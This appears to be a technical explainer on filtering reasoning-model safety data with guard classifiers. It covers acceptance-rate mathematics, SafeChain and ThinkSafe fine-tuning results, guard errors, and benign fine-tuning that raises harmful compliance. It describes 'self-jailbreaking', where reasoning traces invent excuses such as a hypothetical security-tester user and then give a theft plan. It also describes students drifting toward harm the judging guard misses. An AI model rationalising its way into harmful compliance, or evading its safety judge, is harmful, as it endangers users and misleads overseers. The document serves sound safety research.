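Success at pretraining filtering does not show that response filtering works, because response filtering is applied after the model has already been trained on its pretraining corpus. Removing a harmful response from the fine-tuning set does not erase what the model learned during pretraining. The student's safety then depends largely on how readily it complies with harmful requests and on the traits it picks up from its teacher. Harmless-looking examples can make it more compliant, and it may pick up traits through text that shows no sign of them.

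## What does filtering do to the distribution a model learns from?

Filtering removes some of the responses to each prompt and drops some prompts from the training data altogether. Both effects depend on the acceptance rate, which is the probability that the guard passes a response sampled for a given prompt.

The acceptance rate is a probability because language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled four models' responses to 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

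### Filtering the responses to one prompt

For a prompt *x*, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model generating the data writes response *y*. As before, $\varphi(x,y)$ is the guard's verdict, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The acceptance rate $\alpha(x)$ is the total probability of all the responses that the guard passes:

$$\alpha(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\varphi(x,y)$$

Sampling from the model and discarding whatever the guard rejects gives the same result as sampling from the filtered distribution:

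$$p^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\varphi(x,y)}{\alpha(x)}$$

Rejected responses now have probability zero. Dividing by $\alpha(x)$ multiplies all the remaining probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt with a refusal 15% of the time, a legitimate alternative 5% of the time, and harmful instructions 80% of the time. A perfect guard passes only the refusals and alternatives, so $\alpha$ is 0.2. After filtering, refusals make up 75% of the distribution and legitimate alternatives 25%. Each is five times as likely as before, but refusals are still three times as common as alternatives. Filtering cannot change the ratio between two kinds of response that both pass, even if one comes from much better reasoning. It also cannot add a response that the model would never have written.

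### How far filtering moves the target

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions *q* and *p*, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average, over responses drawn from *q*, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under *q* than under *p*. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ usually has a different value.

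Lee and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions containing only accepted responses, $p^{+}$ is the closest to the original *p*. The proof is short. For any accepted response, $p(y\mid x)=\alpha(x)\,p^{+}(y\mid x)$. Substituting this into the definition, for any *q* made up only of accepted responses, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha(x)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The second is never negative, and is zero only when *q* equals $p^{+}$. So the smallest possible distance is $-\log\alpha(x)$, and only the filtered distribution achieves it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same result for models that write mathematical proofs, with a proof checker in place of the guard.

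In the example above, the filtered distribution is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61 nats, from the original. Training only on the refusals would make the target distribution 1.90 nats from the original. The extra 0.29 nats comes from removing legitimate alternatives that the guard would have passed.

At an acceptance rate of 0.9, the distance is about 0.11 nats, so filtering changes the target very little where the model is already safe, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues show that filtering can change the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, by at most $1-\alpha(x)$. When they sampled responses to harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 rejected 0.74% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 11.01% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. On those prompts, filtering could therefore lower the target's accuracy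 by at most about 0.7 percentage points for Qwen3 and 11 for R1.

The same property limits how much safety a model can learn from its own filtered responses. If 99% of its responses to a prompt pass the filter, the filtered data is almost the same as its unfiltered responses.

### Which prompts survive

Jiang and colleagues' all-five rule drops a prompt if any of its five responses fails. If the samples are independent, a prompt with acceptance rate $\alpha(x)$ survives with probability $\alpha(x)^5$, which falls quickly as $\alpha(x)$ falls.

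Take an invented set of 1,000 harmful prompts. Half have an acceptance rate of 0.95 and half have a rate of 0.2.

- In the first half, a prompt survives with probability $0.95^5$, or about 0.774, so about 387 of the 500 remain.
- In the second half, a prompt survives with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, so on average 0.16 of the 500 remain.

A developer would have to build this dataset about six times to expect one prompt from the second half. Filtering therefore removes the prompts on which the model fails. On the prompts that remain, filtering changes the target by only about 0.05 nats, so the student has little to learn from them. This is a likely reason Lee and colleagues saw no safety benefit when they applied the rule to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's own responses.

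Acceptance rates vary widely across real prompts, so a developer can't use the average rate alone to predict how many prompts will pass the filter. Jiang and colleagues sampled their teacher model five times on each of 60 StrongReject prompts, and Llama Guard rated 60% of the responses safe. If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 0.6, about five would have passed the rule that all five responses must be safe. Actually, 20 passed, because the model was consistently safe on some prompts and often unsafe on others.

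The rule would have discarded 80 safe responses, an average of two out of five for each of the 40 prompts that failed it. Jiang and colleagues also report that 36 of the 60 prompts had at least three safe responses. Together, these counts imply that at least 44 prompts had one or more, so a rule that required only one safe response would have kept more than twice as many prompts.

### Other sampling rules

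A developer can keep more of the difficult prompts by using a less strict rule. The simplest is to sample one response per prompt and keep it if it passes. Another is to allow up to five attempts and keep the first response that passes, which keeps a prompt with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^5$. A third is to keep sampling until a response passes, which takes $1/\alpha$ attempts on average. The table applies these rules to the 1,000 invented prompts. Its last column assumes the invented guard from earlier, which has an 85% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate.

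| Rule | Kept from the half with α = 0.95 | Kept from the half with α = 0.2 | Responses generated | Harmful share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must pass | 387 | 0.16 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| One attempt | 475 | 100 | 1,000 | 12.6% |
| First pass in up to five attempts | 500 | 336 | about 2,200 | 28.5% |
| Continue until one passes | 500 | 500 | about 3,000 | 35.4% |

Sampling responses to each prompt until one passes restores the original mix of prompts, and in this example it takes fewer responses than the all-five rule. But harder prompts need many more attempts. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01 takes 100 attempts on average, and if the model never writes an acceptable response, the sampling never ends.

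The larger cost is in the last column. The guard's acceptance rate includes its mistakes. If *s* is the share of a model's responses that are truly safe, and *r* and *f* are again the guard's catch rate and false-alarm rate, then

$$\alpha=s(1-f)+(1-s)(1-r)$$

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses an equivalent formula to model repeated attempts against an imperfect checker. With the invented guard, if the acceptance rate is 0.2, only about 6% of the model's responses are safe, and about 70% of the responses that pass are harmful. Even a model that always complied would have an acceptance rate of 0.15, so resampling would add a harmful response to the dataset after about seven attempts on average.

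The all-five rule avoids most of these errors because it discards the prompts where they are common. Relaxing the rule recovers those prompts but also lets in more of the guard's errors. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples were enough to undo a chat model's refusals, so the extra errors could easily make the student less safe. The figures assume that the guard is equally accurate on every prompt. If it were more accurate on the difficult ones, resampling would be more attractive.

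### How strongly each prompt affects the student

The choice of rule also affects how much each prompt contributes to training. In self-distillation, the average first update from a prompt is

$$w(x)\,\nabla\log\alpha(x)$$

Here $\nabla\log\alpha(x)$ is the change in the weights that raises the log of the acceptance rate fastest, and $w(x)$ is the probability that the prompt supplies a training example.

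*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out two cases. If the developer keeps whatever passes from a fixed number of attempts, each attempt has a weight of $\alpha$, and training raises the average acceptance rate. If the developer continues until a response passes, the weight is 1, and training raises the average of $\log\alpha$, which emphasizes difficult prompts more. If a prompt needs at least one success in *N* attempts, the weight is $1-(1-\alpha)^N$, a factor that also appears in *ANCORA* (2026), a method for training models on problems they set themselves. By the same reasoning, the all-five rule has a weight of $\alpha^5$.

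The other factor is how much room a prompt leaves for improvement. Suppose a small update raises the log-odds of an accepted response by the same amount on every prompt. The log of the acceptance rate then rises in proportion to $1-\alpha$, which is 0.05 for the first half of the invented prompts and 0.8 for the second. The average over the kept examples is about 0.05 under the all-five rule and 0.425 when the developer keeps sampling until a response passes. On average, an example kept by sampling until a pass therefore pushes the student about eight times as hard towards responses that the guard accepts. If the guard is imperfect, some of that push is towards harmful responses that pass.

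### What other fields do about difficult prompts

Researchers who train models on mathematics have the same problem, since a model rarely solves the hardest questions. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular dataset made by sampling solutions to competition problems and discarding the wrong ones. The dataset contained no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems. Tong and colleagues instead sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions, with a limit on the number of attempts. Models trained on the result did better across six mathematics tests than models trained on a dataset of the same size made with an equal number of attempts at every problem.

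Requiring only one success per prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a system that reorders lists of recommendations. Its developers allowed eight attempts per prompt and kept the first acceptable response, but they got one for only about a third of 6,000 prompts. Coverage was 62% for ten-item lists with the smaller of two models, and fell sharply for longer lists. Other developers make more attempts at harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 2, 10 or 100 attempts, depending on difficulty.

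Some developers use nearly the opposite of the all-five rule. To remove both trivial and impossible tasks, *SlimSearcher* (2026), a paper on a web-search agent, ran each query four times and kept it only if some attempts succeeded and others failed. Applied to the invented safety prompts, this rule would keep about 93 from the safer half and 294 from the other.

These methods transfer only partly to safety. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, so extra attempts add few wrong answers. A guard has no such reference, and each extra attempt is another chance for it to make a mistake.

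A better remedy may be to help the model write more good responses. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi et al., 2024) studied mathematics models that repeatedly trained on their own correct solutions. Difficult problems became rarer in the data, and the models stopped improving after about three rounds. The researchers then gave the model hints on problems it had failed, such as the correct answer or part of a solution, which took less compute than sampling many more times. Refusal steering, which adds an instruction to refuse while the model generates the data, does something similar for safety. It can raise the share of responses that are truly safe before the guard filters them, although it also changes which safe responses the model writes.

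### From the target to the trained model

All these results describe the training target, which a trained model only approximates. Lee and colleagues measure the gap as $\delta(x)$, the KL divergence from the target to the trained model. They prove that the guard would reject at most a fraction $1-e^{-\delta(x)}$ of the trained model's responses. The trained model's acceptance rate is therefore certain to exceed the original model's rate, $\alpha(x)$, if $\delta(x)$ is below $-\log\alpha(x)$.

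The condition for that guarantee is hard to meet for long responses. At an acceptance rate of 0.2, the limit is 1.61 nats for the whole response, or about 0.0015 nats per token for the average 1,049-token response in Jiang and colleagues' dataset. Differences in harmless wording count towards the gap as much as differences in safety do. A model can exceed this limit and still become much safer, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

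Two models can also approximate the same target differently. Fine-tuning on filtered samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^{+}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, where $p_\theta$ is the trained model. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that this heavily penalises a model for missing any response in the target, so a model that can't match the target exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. Some of it may go to responses that the filter removed. Reinforcement learning tends to minimise the divergence in the other direction, which concentrates the model on a few acceptable responses. In their experiments on mathematical proofs, two versions of training had the same filtered distribution as their target. The one close to reinforcement learning made many problems easier but left many hard ones unsolved. The one closer to fine-tuning improved fewer problems and lost only three.

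The sampling rule may also matter less than the invented example suggests. Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the optimum, would reach an acceptance rate of 1 on every prompt under any of their weightings. But that assumes training continues on fresh samples and that the model sometimes produces an acceptable response to each prompt. A developer who filters once and trains on a fixed dataset has no examples for the prompts that dropped out.

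On those prompts, the student's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Practice at refusing obvious requests might carry over to harder ones, so that losing the hard prompts would do little damage. The student might instead learn to refuse only the kinds of request it already refused, or become more compliant because most of its examples are helpful answers. Lee and colleagues' bounds do not extend to a different set of prompts, so the only way to find out which of these happens is to test the trained model. If a separate teacher wrote the data, the student also has to move towards the teacher's filtered distribution, which may be much further from its own.

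## Does fine-tuning on guard-approved responses reduce harmful compliance?

The effect differs between student models. Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a dataset whose responses had all passed Llama Guard, made DeepSeek's R1 models comply with fewer harmful requests but made several Qwen3 models comply with many more. In a more direct test, a Qwen3 model trained on its own guard-approved responses became no safer. Neither of the two research groups behind these results reports training on the unfiltered responses, so the filter's own effect can only be inferred.

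### How SafeChain was made

Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, split equally among plain harmful, adversarial harmful, plain harmless and adversarial harmless prompts. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five of the teacher's responses to it as safe, then chose one of the five at random.

| Type of prompt | Kept, out of 12,500 | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
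| Plain harmless | 11,056 | 88.4 |
| Adversarial harmless | 11,056 | 88.4 |
| Plain harmful | 8,591 | 68.7 |
| Adversarial harmful | 9,297 | 74.4 |

The total is exactly 40,000 and the two harmless groups are the same size, so the researchers may have trimmed the set after filtering. The shares are therefore only a rough guide to how often the guard rejected responses. More adversarial than plain harmful prompts survived, which is a little surprising. Either the teacher handled the adversarial prompts better or the guard missed more of the harm in them, and the counts fit both explanations.

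SafeChain's teacher was R1-70B. Lee and colleagues describe it as the full R1, with 685 billion parameters, but Jiang and colleagues name the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference matters because the full R1 is much safer on plain requests. On StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama Guard rated 84.7% of the full R1's responses safe, compared with 55.3% of R1-70B's.

Those failures varied by topic. R1-70B responded harmfully to 66% of StrongReject's requests about non-violent crime and 64% of those about illegal goods and services, but 20% of those about hate and harassment. (The paper describes these figures as safety scores, but the category figures average 44%, which matches the model's overall harmful rate.) If the teacher had the same weaknesses on WildJailbreak, the all-five rule would have removed the most training prompts on the topics where correction was most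 needed.

### SafeChain's own results

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two students, R1-7B and R1-8B, for two epochs on SafeChain. For comparison, they trained both on WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 prompts with safe responses from GPT-3.5, an older model that does not write long traces. The table shows harmful compliance rates, converted from their safety scores, and the last column shows refusal rates on XSTest's harmless prompts, all in percentages.

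| Student and training data | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, no extra training | 63.6 | 50.4 | 3.2 |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 46.6 | 38.8 | 4.4 |
| R1-7B, WJ-40K | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| R1-8B, no extra training | 53.4 | 51.2 | 2.0 |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 37.7 | 37.2 | 2.4 |
| R1-8B, WJ-40K | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

SafeChain cut harmful compliance by about a quarter on both benchmarks, but both students still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the requests. Over-refusal barely changed, rising from 2.0% to 2.4%, a difference of one prompt out of 250.

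WJ-40K did far better with the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses. Jiang and colleagues credit GPT-3.5's strict moderation. The lack of reasoning traces in WJ-40K probably matters too. When the researchers forced the untrained R1-7B to begin with an empty trace, its harmful compliance on StrongReject fell to 0.3%. Students trained on WJ-40K may have become safer partly by learning to skip reasoning. Both students lost more than half their score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and did worse on two maths tests, though they improved on two other coding tests. WJ-40K is therefore a poor replacement for SafeChain in a reasoning model, but it shows that two sets of safe responses to the same prompts can have very different effects on a student.

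### Same prompts, different writer

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to holding the filter constant. To save money, they replaced the teacher's response to 20% or 25% of the SafeChain prompts with a safe response from the student, R1-7B.

| Training data for R1-7B | StrongReject, harmful (%) | WildJailbreak, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 50.4 |
| SafeChain, 25% written by R1-7B | 58.1 | 45.2 |
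| SafeChain, 20% written by R1-7B | 56.2 | 46.0 |
| SafeChain, all written by R1-70B | 46.6 | 38.8 |

Replacing a quarter of the training responses with the student's own removed about two thirds of the safety gain on StrongReject and over half of it on WildJailbreak. This cheaper mixture still did better than no training, but Jiang and colleagues conclude that it maintains the safety improvement, when it kept only part of it. If the student's own responses had taught it nothing, the expected loss would be about a quarter of the gain, so they seem to have pulled the student back towards its existing behaviour. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 310 StrongReject prompts and one training run per mixture.

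Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison using refusal steering. Their R1-1.5B model's safety average, where lower is better, fell by 8.0 points when it trained on its own steered and filtered responses, and by 14.3 points when it trained on those of a similarly sized Qwen3 model. For R1-7B, the average fell by 14.3 points with its own responses and by 25.3 with those of Qwen3-8B. Training on Qwen3 responses weakened reasoning in both R1 models. The steering instruction and the guard stayed the same, so the safety difference came from changing the model that wrote the responses.

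### A student trained on its own approved responses

The most direct test of filtering uses no outside teacher. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B respond to SafeChain prompts without instructing it to refuse, filtered the responses by applying the all-five rule with Llama Guard 3, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. They compared this approach with their own method, ThinkSafe, which adds refusal steering for harmful prompts.

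| Qwen3-8B | Safety average (%), lower is better |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 |
| Own responses, filtered | 21.3 |
| Own responses, steered and filtered | 4.5 |

The safety average is the mean of the harmful compliance rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak and the rate of refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. An increase of 1.7 in the average means the four figures rose by about 7 points in total. The average alone doesn't show whether the model became more compliant, more prone to needless refusals, or both. The researchers sampled only one response to each harmful test prompt, and the change is small enough to be noise, so it is more sensible to conclude that filtering brought no benefit than that it did damage.

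Lee and colleagues plot the results for other model sizes but do not state the numbers. They conclude that the unsteered baseline "fails to produce comparable safety improvements".

A likely reason is that the all-five rule favours prompts the model already handles safely. This selection probably happened twice, because the SafeChain prompts had already passed the rule with R1-70B as the teacher before it was applied to Qwen3-8B's responses. The baseline is therefore a strict form of filtering, and a more lenient sampling rule might have done better.

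The gap between 21.3% and 4.5% does not isolate the effect of steering either, because the two runs differ in both their instruction and their sampling rule. For ThinkSafe, the researchers sampled one response per prompt and kept it if the guard approved it. The paper does not include a run with one unsteered response per prompt, which would separate the two changes.

The guard itself had very little to do in the steered runs. These are the percentages of steered responses to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 rejected:

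| Model family | Smallest model | Next size | Next size | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 4.84 | 3.29 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| R1 (1.5B, 7B, 8B) | 12.86 | 2.93 | 0.48 | n/a |

SafeChain has 17,888 harmful prompts. If Lee and colleagues used all of them, the guard removed only about 29 responses to harmful prompts from Qwen3-8B's data. Removing 29 responses seems very unlikely to account for much of a fall from 19.6% to 4.5%. But in other experiments, training on small numbers of harmful examples has undone chat models' refusals, so the possibility is worth testing with one training run without the filter, which would take little compute. For R1-1.5B, the guard would have removed about 2,300 responses, so the filter could easily have mattered.

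The guard's verdicts can also be useful in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model this way, using the probability that Llama Guard 3 gave to "safe" as the main reward. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average and discouraged the rest. Its safety average, where lower is safer, improved from 48.2% to 37.0% with no instruction to refuse. This method counts rejected responses against the model instead of discarding them, and it keeps using prompts with mixed responses. That may be why training with the same guard improved safety here, although differences in model size and training method rule out a precise comparison with the filtered Qwen3-8B run.

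### SafeChain on nine students

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned nine models on SafeChain as published. The table gives the harmful compliance rate, in percent, before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Student | StrongReject | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.45 → 72.84 | 68.44 → 58.64 | 52.80 → 49.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.10 → 57.51 | 52.66 → 47.34 | 51.10 → 43.85 |
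| Qwen3-4B | 8.31 → 41.21 | 38.21 → 43.69 | 43.00 → 39.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.47 → 38.95 | 35.05 → 41.20 | 38.35 → 36.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.19 → 46.65 | 29.90 → 46.01 | 35.05 → 38.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.11 → 46.65 | 35.71 → 42.86 | 36.45 → 36.45 |
| R1-1.5B | 82.11 → 76.68 | 67.28 → 59.30 | 51.55 → 46.95 |
| R1-7B | 63.58 → 54.63 | 56.98 → 51.00 | 53.15 → 45.85 |
| R1-8B | 53.99 → 46.33 | 52.33 → 44.52 | 49.70 → 42.45 |

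All three R1 models improved on all three benchmarks, which confirms the direction of Jiang and colleagues' results, but the improvements were smaller. On StrongReject, R1-7B's harmful compliance rate fell by 9 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment, compared with 17 in the original paper. Lee and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of two and used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. These differences may explain part of the gap.

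The results for the six Qwen3 models are mixed. On StrongReject, harmful compliance rose for all six, and the increases were very large for models with at least 4 billion parameters. On HarmBench, it fell for the two smallest models and rose for the other four. On WildJailbreak, it fell for four, stayed level for one and rose for one. SafeChain's training prompts come from WildJailbreak, so what the students learn probably transfers most easily to that benchmark.

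On StrongReject, the students' final harmful rates cluster around the teacher's. The six students with at least 4 billion parameters started with rates between 3% and 64%, and all finished between 39% and 55%. R1-70B's own rate was 44.7% in Jiang and colleagues' test. The students were fine-tuned only on guard-approved responses, yet they ended up about as unsafe as the teacher was without a filter. If fine-tuning moves students towards their teacher, SafeChain should lower the harmful rate of students that start above R1-70B's rate and raise it for those that start below, as it did for these six.

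The two smallest Qwen3 models do not fit this account. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose well above the teacher's rate, and the smallest started above that rate and still rose. Harmless-looking training data may have made these models more compliant in general, in addition to any influence from the teacher. The table also does not isolate the filter's effect, because training on SafeChain gave each student a new teacher, a new style of trace and tens of thousands of helpful answers along with the guard's selection.

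### When the filter is also the judge

Both groups used a version of Llama Guard to filter the data and again to score the trained models. This tends to make filtering look more effective than it is. If the guard misses some kind of harm, examples of it stay in the training data, the student model learns to produce it, and the same guard misses it in the test.

Suppose a student's true harmful rate is 50%, and the guard catches 85% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The measured rate is

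$$0.50\times 0.85+0.50\times 0.03=0.44$$

Now suppose that training on filtered data leaves the true rate at 50% but shifts the harmful responses towards styles that the guard detects less reliably, so it catches only 70% of them. The measured rate falls to 36.5%, and the student appears to have improved by 7.5 points although it is no safer. In Lee and colleagues' test, SafeChain's measured benefit for R1-8B on StrongReject was 7.7 points, so a shift of this kind could in principle account for all of it.

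Llama Guard makes enough errors that a student could shift toward harmful responses it misses, though nobody has shown that these students did. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it agreed with human labels more often than four other judges did, on 88.2% of 272 responses from reasoning models. They had started with 360 responses and dropped those their labellers were unsure about, so the guard's agreement on less clear-cut responses is probably lower. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 varied greatly with the kind of text. Its F1 score was 85.1% on HarmBench responses, 70.8% on WildGuard's test and 44.4% on SafeRLHF. Correcting mislabelled test examples raised the average by only about two points.

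Lee and colleagues filtered ThinkSafe's data with WildGuard but kept Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The safety average changed by less than one point for each of seven models, so ThinkSafe's gains don't depend on using the same model as filter and judge. But the steered data contained few unsafe responses before filtering, at least for the larger models, so the experiment is weak evidence about SafeChain, where the filter removed far more.

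A shared guard explains the increases among the Qwen3 models less convincingly, because the harm it misses would tend to lower the measured rates, not raise them. The judge could still have exaggerated harm by reading the traces. Jiang and colleagues score the trace and the answer together, and Lee and colleagues' nearly identical figure for the untrained R1-7B suggests that they do the same. The R1 models gave safe answers after unsafe traces in 22.4% of their responses to StrongReject, but in only 8.1% of their responses to WildJailbreak.

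The Qwen3 students may have picked up R1's habit of working through a harmful request before refusing it. In that case, the judge would record a large increase on StrongReject and a much smaller one on WildJailbreak, which is roughly what the table shows. But to explain the whole 34-point rise for Qwen3-8B, such responses would have to be about one and a half times as common as they were among the R1 models, so some of the increase probably comes from the answers themselves. Scoring the answers separately from the reasoning would show whether it does.

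An evaluation by another group also suggests that SafeChain is a fairly weak form of safety training. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), the SafeChain-trained R1-8B had an average harm score of 0.19 out of 1 on StrongReject, while a rival model trained to reason about safety scored 0.00. The SafeChain model fully refused only 25.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 87.0% for the rival. A response that isn't a full refusal may still be harmless, and the rival models also refused more safe prompts than the original R1 models, so the refusal figures overstate the difference in safety.

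### Smaller datasets, chosen differently

SafeChain's weakness does not come from having too few examples. Lee and colleagues also tested STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples. Its developers gave a larger teacher model written safety policies to guide its reasoning, then used a language model to judge the responses and select the best. STAR-1 lowered harmful compliance on all three benchmarks for all seven models that Lee and colleagues trained on it. On StrongReject, it cut R1-8B's harmful compliance rate from 53.99% to 3.51%, while SafeChain cut it only to 46.33%. STAR-1 also raised over-refusal, in R1-8B's case from 0.4% to 12.0%.

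Strict selection may have contributed to STAR-1's success, but the policies also changed what the teacher wrote before any selection took place, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. At most, it suggests that selection works better when the judge looks for good reasoning as well as the absence of harm.

*AdvChain* (2025) makes the comparison with 1,000 examples from each dataset. Models trained on SafeChain had higher attack success rates than models trained on AdvChain's examples, which teach a model to correct harmful reasoning partway through. SafeChain did worse even though the judge, again Llama Guard 3, was a version of the guard that approved its data and scored only the final answer, ignoring unsafe traces.

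### Would unfiltered responses have been worse?

They probably would have been for a student that starts out safe. SafeChain's counts give a rough idea of how much the filter removed. Of the 25,000 harmful prompts, 17,888, or 71.6%, survived the all-five rule. If the five samples are independent, the survival rate is the average of $\alpha^5$ across prompts, and that average limits what the average acceptance rate $\bar\alpha$ can be:

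$$\bar\alpha^{\,5}\;\le\;0.716\;\le\;\bar\alpha$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $\alpha^5$ is never larger than $\alpha$, and the left-hand one because the average of fifth powers is at least the fifth power of the average. So $\bar\alpha$ is between 0.716 and 0.935, which means the guard rejected between 6% and 28% of the teacher's responses to harmful prompts. The rate would be near 6% if all prompts were about equally difficult, and near 28% if the teacher was always safe on some prompts and always unsafe on the rest. The true rate is probably well inside this range, though any trimming after the filter would lower it.

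Without a filter, a training set with one response per prompt would have included between about 1,600 and 7,100 responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. In experiments on ordinary chat models, training on a few hundred harmful examples or fewer seriously damaged safety. Qwen3-8B complied with only 4.47% of StrongReject's requests before training, so its compliance had a lot of room to rise, and it might well have exceeded 38.95% with unfiltered data. R1-7B already complied with more than half of the requests, so imitating a teacher that complied less often might have reduced its compliance even without a filter.

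## Why can harmful compliance rise when no training example is harmful?

Training on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with requests it still recognises as harmful, and a content filter has nothing to remove from that data.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, measured the effect in nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made these models by training existing Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 models to reason about mathematics, science or code, using imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Yong and Bach gave StrongReject's harmful prompts to each reasoning model and to the model it came from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

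Strict scoring can't explain the rise, because the original models were scored by the same rule and stayed under 5%. GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

The models could also still recognize harm. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This test is weaker than it looks, because every prompt was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

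### How a model talks itself into complying

Some of the harmful answers followed self-jailbreaking. In one case, a user asked the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model's trace described this as a serious crime, then raised the possibility that the user was a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The model then gave a plan. Other traces included assumptions that the request was hypothetical, fictional or educational, that answering might do some good, or that the user lived somewhere with different laws. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

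The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched that data for phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user", "hypothetical" and "fiction", and found none. A phrase search could miss a looser form of self-jailbreaking, such as making convenient assumptions about an ambiguous puzzle, and a safety classifier would pass such text too.

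Self-jailbreaking accounts for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so many of them must have another explanation. GPT-5 labelled the traces and found 93% of those that people had marked as self-jailbreaking, so missed cases are unlikely to make up the difference.

### Compliance and perceived harm

To see what had changed inside the models, Yong and Bach examined activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Researchers can often associate a trait with a direction in these numbers, so that the activations lie further along the direction when the model shows more of the trait. Yong and Bach extracted two directions from the Qwen model that s1.1-7B came from:

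- **Compliance.** They asked the model safety-related questions from XSTest, with system prompts telling it either to help with everything or to refuse everything, and contrasted its activations in the two cases.
- **Perceived harmfulness.** They asked the model to classify questions as safe or unsafe, with system prompts that steered it towards one label or the other, and made the same contrast.

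If $h_l$ is the model's activation at layer *l* and $v_l$ is the direction at that layer, the score is

$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

where *V* joins the directions from all the layers into one vector, so that scores from different layers are comparable. At the end of a harmful prompt, s1.1-7B scored much higher on compliance than the original Qwen model. It was therefore more inclined to comply before it had written any of its trace.

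Yong and Bach then tested the effect of the self-jailbreaking sentences. In 102 hand-labelled cases, they stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer labelled it self-jailbreaking. They left the text before it unchanged. The table shows how much each version of the sentence changed the two scores.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
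|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but it does not show that the model would have refused without them, because the table reports activations, not final answers.

In a steering experiment, Yong and Bach added a multiple of the perceived-harmfulness direction to s1.1-7B's activations at each step after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, the model went on to outline how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. It refused more often as the multiple increased. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters more in ordinary use.

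Self-jailbreaking sentences don't always lead to harmful answers. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a small amount of safety reasoning, its compliance score fell, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained such sentences. These rationalisations probably affect the answer mainly when a model is already inclined to comply.

### The same change without a reasoning trace

If greater compliance is the underlying change, it should also appear in models that write no trace. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions.

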